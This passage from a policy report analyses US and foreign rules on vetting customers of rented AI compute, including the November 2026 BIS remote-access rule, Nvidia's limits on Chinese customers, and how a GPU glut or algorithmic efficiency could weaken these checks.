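| Tens of thousands of linked accelerators | A few large providers, including some abroad | Months, possibly the whole project |

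### The customer identification rule that stalled

A legal duty could make providers refuse more consistently. It would set a minimum standard that even the laxest seller had to meet, give all providers the same list and threshold, and protect those that pass on warnings. It would also give them all the same blind spots. Today the one firm duty American providers share is to refuse people and companies under US sanctions. Their other checks are mostly voluntary.

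In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed to change this. American cloud providers would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers and make their foreign resellers do the same. They would also have had to report foreign customers who used their machines to train large models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal resembled part of Egan and Heim's KYC scheme, but it left out similar checks on American customers.

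It rested on two executive orders. Donald Trump signed the first in January 2021 because foreign hackers were using American cloud services. Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, Executive Order 14110, added the reports on training.

The department took comments until the end of April 2024 and hadn't finished the rule when Biden left office. Trump repealed Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports. The 2021 order stayed in force, so the department could still require identity checks, but it isn't known to have issued a final rule.

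In January 2026, BIS, the Commerce Department's export control office, began considering applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, where it had previously presumed it would refuse. One of its conditions was a know-your-customer (KYC) requirement: Chinese buyers had to have procedures for vetting their customers to prevent unauthorized remote use. American cloud providers had no such requirement for their ordinary customers.

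The same rule also required sellers to certify that exports to China would not delay orders from American customers. The US government was therefore prepared to regulate who got chips first, but it ranked customers by country rather than by how they would use the chips.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress wrote American export controls for goods that cross borders. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that a cloud company generally doesn't export anything when a foreign customer uses its computers (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, 2026). That left doubt about whether BIS could require a license for renting out a chip, as it can for selling one.

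The Remote Access Security Act would remove the doubt by adding remote access to the activities BIS may control. The House passed the current version by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, after an earlier version it passed in September 2024 stalled in the Senate. The Act would not restrict rentals by itself, because BIS would still have to write rules on which chips, customers and uses need a license.

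The House and Senate texts differ in scope. IAPS points out that the Senate text covers only infrastructure as a service, so it would apply to a company that rents raw machines to train a model but not to the same company training on a platform the provider manages. IAPS wants the Senate to close that gap, which would otherwise give a refused customer an obvious alternative. The House text is broad enough that it could also let BIS control access to finished models.

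The Senate's version is closer to a safety law in one respect. Its examples of remote access that BIS could control include access used to train models that could help someone design weapons of mass destruction or attack computer systems. But it applies only to people and organizations connected with China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

The Remote Access Security Act went to the Senate Banking Committee, and no report of a Senate vote had appeared by early December 2026. Supporters of a stalled bill often try to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. According to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, three other export control bills were set in July to join the Senate's version for 2027: the AI Overwatch Act, the Match Act and the Chip Security Act. Chow didn't name the Remote Access Security Act among them.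 By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defense bill, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*. The chambers have to agree on a single text, so the act could still be added.

### The November 2026 rule

Without waiting for Congress, BIS issued a rule, effective November 19, that restricts rented capacity by regulating the chips themselves. A seller needs a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the seller knows the data center will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. A subsidiary elsewhere counts if its ultimate parent is in one of those countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

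"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value it works on. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. INF Tech's block in Indonesia would be about seven times the limit, and Datasection's would be about 45 times.

The threshold targets large projects. If each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, 760 of them would take more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations. They could complete a training run of 10^23 operations, enough for some specialized biology models, in about four days. A Chinese customer that wanted to train a small but dangerous model could therefore stay far below the threshold.

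Data centers that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". An operator that already has all the chips it needs might ignore this threat, but not one that wants to grow and depends on American technology. Morrison Foerster adds that some of the rule's claims about whether past arrangements were legal are arguable, so some operators may contest it.

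The rule also pushes providers towards more uniform checks. Data centers must perform "robust due diligence on their customers", including on direct and indirect ownership (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). This is the first broad American requirement of its kind for rented AI capacity, and it also applies to foreign operators.

Exporters now also need licenses to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS thinks people there are more likely than usual to pass them on. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if monthly reports are filed (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The recommendation systems that shops and social media companies use are also exempt.

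BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is unusual, and that it is meant to stop customers from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The rule took effect too recently for anyone to know how many customers have lost capacity or where they have gone.

### Nvidia's instructions to its partners

A supplier can also make many sellers refuse the same customers. On November 3, 2026, two weeks before the rule appeared, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told cloud companies to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers. According to Stan, Nvidia's staff gave the instruction verbally, it covers only new contracts, and Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it. InternetUA's *Nvidia зобов'язала дата-центри продавати щонайменше 51% послуг не китайським клієнтам* (2026), a Ukrainian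 summary of the report, says that the instruction applies worldwide and that Nvidia's sales and regional teams check that partners comply.

Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, quotes one reaction that "it will definitely hurt business." This is plausible for a neocloud that built its data center around one Chinese customer. The effect on Chinese customers as a group is less certain, because the instruction limits each partner's share of Chinese business, not the total.

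Suppose two neoclouds have 10,000 accelerators each, and one rents 8,000 to Chinese companies and the other 1,000. Under the instruction, each may rent them up to 4,900, so the combined limit of 9,800 is above the 9,000 they rent now. When its contracts come up for renewal, the first neocloud has to stop renting 3,100 accelerators to Chinese companies, and those companies could rent the same number from the second. In a shortage the second may have nothing free, so the move could take months. But the first would then have 3,100 accelerators to rent to other customers, perhaps including some of the second's, which would free capacity there.

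Under the instruction, a neocloud can also choose which Chinese customers to drop. A hospital and a military contractor count the same towards the 49%, so the neocloud would presumably keep whichever customers pay the most.

*Nvidia builds a white list* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Nvidia had tightened its vetting in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan under pressure from Washington, and that more than half of its previous customers there were no longer cleared to buy. A company left off Nvidia's list of approved buyers can't simply go to Dell instead, because Dell's servers contain Nvidia's chips. This is close to the case of identical checks in the earlier arithmetic. Excluded companies can make changes and reapply, so an honest one has some chance of being approved later, but Nvidia judges the new application too.

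Then in late November Nvidia stopped server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Server makers including Dell and Supermicro told buyers there that Nvidia would not allow their orders to leave, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia halts server shipments to Singapore and others* (2026). It was unclear whether this was a temporary pause while the companies worked out how to comply with the new rule. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore firm that rents out Nvidia chips, of passing some on to China. But the halt applies equally to buyers who aren't under suspicion, such as a Thai university waiting for a server.

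A halt of this kind removes the customer's alternatives more thoroughly than any provider could, but it also removes them for everyone else in the country. Banks create the same problem when they de-risk by dropping whole groups of customers.

### Europe, Britain and China

The European Union does not generally require cloud companies to vet customers. Its AI Act places the main duties on the developer. A company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 operations must notify the European Commission and assess the model's risks, wherever it rented the machines. The cloud provider doesn't have to check that the developer has done so. However, in October 2025 the EU imposed sanctions restricting AI and high-performance computing services for Russian customers.

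Similarly, Britain enforces sanctions and has cybersecurity rules that require cloud companies to protect their own systems, but it doesn't require them to find out what customers are training.

China comes closest to checking every user's identity. Its Cybersecurity Law requires companies that provide internet access and many online services to verify who their users are. Under rules from 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public and finds a user doing something illegal must warn the user, limit what the service will do for them or cut them off, and must report the case. Western rules rarely mention limiting service as a step short of a ban. But Chinese law also treats a good deal of political speech as illegal, so the same powers serve censorship.

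These differences give a customer many opportunities to move between countries. The American rules reach furthest abroad because nearly all advanced accelerators depend on American technology. Those rules would reach less far if Chinese chips became good substitutes.

### Whether controls on a country also reduce misuse

The November rule is based on where a customer has its headquarters and how much capacity it gets. A data center in Japan needs a license for new chips if it will use 1,000 H100s to serve a Chinese insurer, but not, under this part of the rule, if it will use them to serve a German or American company that plans to build a cyberweapon. The rule also would not have affected CyberCartel's attacks or the Chinese state-backed group that Anthropic caught in 2025, because both groups used ordinary model accounts.

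The rule could still prevent some serious harm. A foreign government that wants to train a model for weapons design or large-scale hacking needs a lot of capacity and has few places to get it, so a refusal that applies across borders could delay it by months or years. People who see this as the main danger will consider a control on countries a safety measure. It will seem less useful to those who worry more about criminals, or about any lab losing control of its model, because it does little about either risk and also stops many harmless Chinese projects.

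Cutting Chinese AI companies' access to rented capacity abroad might also hinder attackers indirectly. Companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI release open-weight models that people worldwide run on their own machines, and attackers have used DeepSeek's. Without that rented capacity, the companies' next models might be weaker or arrive later, which would leave a poorer substitute for refused attackers, but also a poorer model for hospitals that use open-weight models to keep patient records on site. The companies might instead train on Chinese chips, where American providers could not see what they were doing.

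BIS could do more about misuse through its licenses, for example by requiring a data center to monitor what licensed customers do. The customer checks could also help, since a provider that already pays staff to trace a customer's owners could, at little extra cost, ask what the machines are for. But the duty Johnson quotes focuses on ownership and control, so a provider might satisfy it without learning what the customer is training.

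## What happens to customer checks when capacity becomes abundant

During a shortage, a provider loses little revenue by refusing a suspicious customer, because others are waiting for the same machines. The refused customer also has fewer other providers to turn to. Both advantages would shrink if capacity became abundant. By late November 2026, the shortage was already easing for some customers.

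### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

Jassy said in October that AWS had already sold a good chunk of its 2028 capacity. A month later, parts of the rental market had what The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* calls "a sudden overhang of supply". Parekh (2026) reports in *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* that SpaceX cut its asking rent for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the B200 generation) from about $15 per GPU-hour to between $10 and $12. Anthropic also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's older H200s. SpaceX is offering them to new tenants for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, while the market rate is $6.53.

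Rental prices have so far fallen by less than they rose earlier. Ornn's index of actual rental deals shows B200 prices down about 9% since early November, but Parekh puts them 48% above their late-August level.

In June, JPMorgan estimated that AI chip shipments would rise from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027. The 43% increase in 2027 would produce a glut only if demand grew more slowly. SemiAnalysis expects more chips from Google and Amazon in 2027 and thinks the new export rule may push other chips back to the US. It has also cut its forecast of world spending on accelerators in 2028 from $1.04 trillion to $758 billion, partly because financing is getting harder, according to 东方财富网's *SemiAnalysis重磅报告来袭！美国芯片或会过剩 已看到价格降温迹象* (2026). Lower spending would mean fewer new chips, so this forecast doesn't clearly indicate a glut in 2028.

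The technology analysts Ben Bajarin and Jay Goldberg disagreed on a podcast in September about chip supply over the same years. According to 鲍's summary, suppliers only began their big expansion after signing long contracts in late 2025 and early 2026, and a chip factory takes two to three years to build. Bajarin therefore expects 2027 to be the tightest year, with demand still 5% to 10% above supply in 2028. Goldberg expects a glut, as in earlier chip booms, because so many factories will open together. He also warns that customers who fear a shortage order the same chips from several suppliers, then cancel the extra orders once deliveries speed up.

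Something similar could be true of AWS's bookings. A customer with a signed contract can't cancel as easily, but it can rent out what it doesn't need. Brokers say some AI startups are quietly trying to do this, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. So AWS could be sold out in 2028 while its customers compete to rent out spare machines. Anyone renting them would be dealing with a startup that never planned to vet customers.

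### Where capacity loosens first

A general glut in 2027 seems less likely than a patchy one. Older chips are already coming back onto the market, and they can still train powerful models. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so the 50,000 H200s that Anthropic is giving up could reach the 2023 executive order's reporting threshold of 10^26 operations in about 58 days. Renting them for that long would cost around $350 million at SpaceX's asking price, so few customers could afford it.

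Using models has also become cheaper, even though renting chips has become more expensive. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, attributes the fall in token prices to cheaper open-source models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Parekh, Anthropic's prices have nearly halved since late August. Lower prices don't prove that the labs have spare chips, because the labs may be accepting lower profits to win customers.

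Lower token prices help people who misuse models, whatever caused the drop. At half the price, the illustrative $16,000 hacking campaign described earlier would cost $8,000. Spending limits set in dollars also loosen as prices fall. A new customer limited to $500 a month could buy twice as many tokens, although the lab would have no more reason to trust that customer.

The market is also splitting by region. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that some data center operators with Chinese tenants have been trying to sell their Nvidia chips since BIS issued its November rule, and that banks have paused loans for related projects. If many of those chips go to the US, capacity will become easier to get for American customers and harder to get for Chinese companies.

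Electricity may stay scarce for longer than chips. SemiAnalysis thinks GPUs are now easier to obtain than powered data center space, but that data centers could be in surplus by 2028, according to 华尔街见闻's *SemiAnalysis：现在GPU过剩，2028年数据中心就过剩了*. Customers who want tens of thousands of new, linked accelerators will therefore probably be the last to benefit from a surplus. Reviews before allocation are most useful for these customers, so an uneven surplus would weaken those reviews less than a general one.

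### What holds each check in place

Queues for machines exist because of the shortage and will shorten when it ends. Google's flex-start queue has little purpose in a region with idle accelerators. Losing the queue would make little difference to safety, since Google isn't known to use it to screen customers.

Manual quota reviews also guard against unpaid bills, so a provider with idle GPUs would probably keep its low starting limits but approve increases faster and with fewer questions.

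Changes to medium-sized orders would harm safety more. A customer who wants 5,000 accelerators from AWS currently has to negotiate, because that is more than Capacity Blocks allow. If AWS had thousands of idle GPUs, it would have good reason to raise that limit and let software take the order. AWS would then lose a check without having decided to remove it, because its sales staff would no longer have a chance to ask what the machines were for.

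Vetting would also cost providers more in a glut because honest customers could go elsewhere to avoid it. Suppose a provider reviews 500 orders a year, each for 1,000 GPUs over 90 days, and 5% of the customers switch to a competitor to escape the paperwork. In a shortage, other customers take those 25 places. When machines are idle, each lost order costs the provider about $7.6 million, on the figures used earlier. That comes to about $190 million a year, compared with $8 million in staff time for all 500 reviews.

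When capacity is abundant, providers are more likely to relax enforcement of their usage policies than to drop the policies themselves. Written policies cost almost nothing to keep, and a provider that deleted its ban on cyberattacks would damage its reputation. Enforcement is easier to relax because outsiders rarely see it. Providers also have a financial reason to relax it, since one that closes a paying account during a glut may not find another customer for the machines.

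Once a provider has built an identity system, checking another customer costs little, so the provider has less reason to drop the checks. But AWS and Microsoft had working application processes for AI models and dropped most of them. Labs have a stronger reason to keep vetting customers for hacking and biology models, because a lab that gave such a model to an attacker would face public anger and probably government action. More chips wouldn't weaken that reason, but an open-weight model with the same abilities would, since attackers could use it without applying to anyone.

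KYC duties and export controls rest on law, so they would survive a glut, though enforcement might get harder. Morrison Foerster explains that the November rule covers later changes of use, so an operator that bought chips to serve German customers may need a license before it rents idle chips to large Chinese customers. The rule also counts the capacity of linked data centers together. But its threat to restrict future exports means little to an operator that can't rent out the chips it already has. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and companies with idle machines have a strong motive to ask for a higher threshold.

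The table lists predictions that follow from this reasoning and apply if B200 rents fall below their January 2026 low of $4.29 and stay there for six months.

| Control | Prediction | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Queues for machines | Mostly disappear | Long waits continue despite low rents |
| Quota reviews | Faster, with fewer questions | Providers start asking about owners or purpose before raising limits |
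| Negotiation of medium-sized orders | Software handles more of them | AWS and Google keep their booking limits, or add a question about purpose |
| Usage policies | Same text, weaker enforcement | Audits or published figures show that providers close a larger share of abusive accounts |
| Identity checks on ordinary accounts | No stricter, perhaps weaker | A large provider demands documents from all new customers without a legal duty |
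| Vetting for restricted models | Stays | A lab drops it before comparable models are freely available |
| Legal duties | Stay | BIS raises its threshold or suspends the rule because operators have unrented machines |

### Rents and checks since 2023

The rental market has already been through one cycle. In 2023, customers paid as much as $8 an hour for an H100, and many had to make long commitments to get one. By October 2024, several resale sites offered H100s for less than $2 an hour, according to *$2 H100s*, an essay by Eugene Cheah of the AI company Featherless. Prices fell partly because companies had reserved more than they needed and were renting out the rest, as some are doing again now. In June 2025, AWS cut its prices for some Nvidia machines by up to 45%. Rents rose again during 2026.

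Customer checks didn't obviously follow GPU rental prices. OpenAI stopped reviewing customers' applications before launch in March 2023, as the first shortage was taking hold. H100s were fairly cheap to rent when OpenAI introduced ID checks for organizations in April 2025 and when Anthropic excluded Chinese-owned companies that September. AWS simplified access to Bedrock's models a month later. The labs vetted customers most strictly in 2026, for models such as Mythos, when the market was tight.

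Shortages may still affect customer checks. Models became more dangerous over the same period, which gave labs a separate reason to add checks. Spare capacity was also uneven. In spring 2025, neoclouds were cutting their rental prices while OpenAI was short of GPUs for its own services, and Sam Altman complained that demand for a new image generator was melting them. If vetting loosened anywhere, it was most likely at those neoclouds, but there is no good public record of how many customers they refused before or after prices fell.

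### How OpenAI ended its waiting lists

OpenAI's first waiting lists are better documented. In 2020, the company launched its API for GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT. Developers had to join a list, and OpenAI vetted them manually before giving them access, according to ITPro's *OpenAI tool previously thought 'too dangerous' for the public goes generally available*. When it ended the list in November 2021, OpenAI (2021) wrote that its "progress with safeguards" made this possible, pointing to a free content filter and models that followed instructions better. The announcement didn't mention computing capacity.

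OpenAI still reviewed each application before it went live, but it dropped that check too in March 2023. It announced the change in *Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs* and credited better automated monitoring. A spokesperson said that the vast majority of applications had passed the review. Over about 16 months, OpenAI had moved from approving people before they could try the model to monitoring what they did with it.

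The waitlist for DALL·E 2, which makes images from text, ended in September 2022. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) again attributed the change to safety improvements, including filters that were better at rejecting sexual and violent requests. But in the same announcement's timeline, OpenAI said that introducing pricing that summer had allowed it to add more than a million users. Before that, it had been admitting about 1,000 a week. Safeguards may have allowed OpenAI to end the waitlist, but charging for images seems to have paid for most of the growth.

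Competition probably mattered too. AI21 Labs had released a rival to GPT-3 in August 2021 with no waiting list. Stability AI released the open-weight image model Stable Diffusion in August 2022, about five weeks before OpenAI ended the DALL·E list. A waiting list protects the public much less once people can get a similar model elsewhere. OpenAI mentioned neither competitor in its announcements and had an obvious interest in emphasizing safety.

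In July 2023, OpenAI gave GPT-4 access to existing API customers with a record of successful payments and said it would raise their limits "depending on compute availability", according to its *GPT-4 API general availability*. Because OpenAI cited capacity then, its silence about chips in 2021 and 2022 is a little more informative. During the 2023 shortage, it chose customers by whether they had paid and didn't mention what they were building.

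### What bank lending suggests

Economists have studied how banks' checks on borrowers change over the lending cycle. In *Lending Booms and Lending Standards* (2006), Giovanni Dell'Ariccia and Robert Marquez modeled banks that know their own past borrowers but can't tell whether other applicants are new to borrowing or have been turned down elsewhere. Banks can screen these applicants by demanding collateral, which people with bad projects are less willing to put up.

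Suppose 20 applicants refused by other banks apply to another bank along with 80 newcomers. One applicant in five has already been refused, so demanding collateral is worthwhile. In a boom, the same 20 might apply along with 980 newcomers, so only one in 50 has been refused. A bank that still demanded collateral would lose many good borrowers to competitors and avoid few bad ones. Banks therefore relax their standards, lend more and become more exposed to a crisis.

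Unlike a chip glut, which comes from new supply, the boom in this model comes from new borrowers. Applied to cloud providers, the model predicts that checks will be weakest when many honest new customers arrive, which can happen during a shortage. OpenAI's decision of March 2023 fits this prediction well. ChatGPT had appeared three months earlier, developers were eager to use the API, and nearly all the applications OpenAI reviewed were acceptable.

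*Credit Booms and Lending Standards* (Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven, 2012) studies a case closer to a glut, American mortgage lending before the 2008 crisis. It found that lenders refused fewer applicants in areas where lending had grown fastest, and that established lenders refused fewer where new competitors had entered the market. Neoclouds that bought too many chips could put the same pressure on AWS and Google to refuse fewer customers.

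A bank, however, eventually loses money on a bad loan and usually becomes stricter afterwards. A cloud provider gets paid even if its customer builds a weapon, and the victims bear most of the harm. Its standards may therefore start lower than a bank's and recover only after a scandal or a new law. Cloud providers also have no good equivalent of collateral, because prepayment shows that a customer has money but not what it intends to do with the capacity.

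A cloud provider can stop serving a customer within minutes, whereas a bank can't easily recover money that a borrower has spent. So weak initial checks are less dangerous if the provider monitors customers closely afterwards, but a company that only rents out machines sees too little of what customers do with them to rely on this.

### How a glut could improve checks

Some evidence supports the opposite prediction, that checks get worse in a shortage and better when machines are idle. AWS and Microsoft loosened their checks on model customers during a shortage. A provider with a long queue can earn more by signing one very large contract than by checking hundreds of small customers, and its staff are busy finding capacity for clients who have already paid.

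Spare capacity could make misuse screening less expensive, because screening also runs on AI chips. In 2025, Anthropic reported that an early version of the classifiers it uses to block dangerous answers increased the computing needed to run a model by 23.7%. In a full data center, that would reduce the number of requests the company could serve by about 19%. If a quarter of the machines were idle, the classifiers could run on those for little more than the cost of electricity. Anthropic's classifiers now need much less computing, which weakens this argument, but more thorough checks, such as having a strong model study an account's whole history, could still use a lot of capacity.

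A glut of capacity lowers revenue, which leaves cloud providers less money for human reviewers. Companies under financial pressure often cut staff who don't bring in sales. During the layoffs of 2022 and 2023, Twitter and Meta both cut people who worked on trust and safety. Indebted neoclouds are more exposed to this pressure than the big clouds. Shares in two of them, CoreWeave and Nebius, fell 11% in one day in November as investors worried about a glut, according to a report quoted by Parekh.

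The effect of a glut would vary between providers. A profitable AI lab could use spare chips to monitor its models better. A neocloud with debts and empty racks would be tempted to accept anyone who could pay. An attacker who wants to run an open-weight model needs only one willing seller, so stricter monitoring at the labs wouldn't make up for lax neoclouds.

### Efficiency gains and size thresholds

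Even if every accelerator stayed rented, better training methods would gradually weaken reviews that depend on the size of an order. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that between 2012 and 2023 the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14. If *C* is the amount needed today and the trend continues, the amount needed after *t* months is:

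*C* × 2^(−*t*/8)

After four years, or six halvings, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.6 × 10^24, a 64th as much.

With the 760 or so H100s that the November export rule allows, for example, a Chinese company would need more than ten years to reach that capability today, but four years from now it could do so in about two months. Better algorithms would loosen the limit, but faster chips wouldn't, because BIS counts total processing performance. Companies can also save computing power by training on a stronger model's answers, as Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of doing with Claude.

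The actual decline may be slower for small developers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the measured gain appears only in large training runs, so a group with a few hundred chips might wait longer than the formula suggests.

Large orders would also still be worth reviewing. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) points out that the developers with the most computing power benefit from better methods too, so they will usually reach a new capability first. A fixed threshold can still identify those developers and give defenders time to prepare, but it becomes less and less useful for stopping others from reaching the same capability later.

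Providers or regulators could lower the threshold to keep pace, but they would then have to review more customers. If the number of customers above the threshold doubled each time it was halved, six halvings over four years would raise a provider's reviews from 500 large orders a year to 32,000. At $16,000 each, those reviews would cost $512 million a year. Most of the added customers would be ordinary businesses and universities, so a larger share of the warnings would be false.
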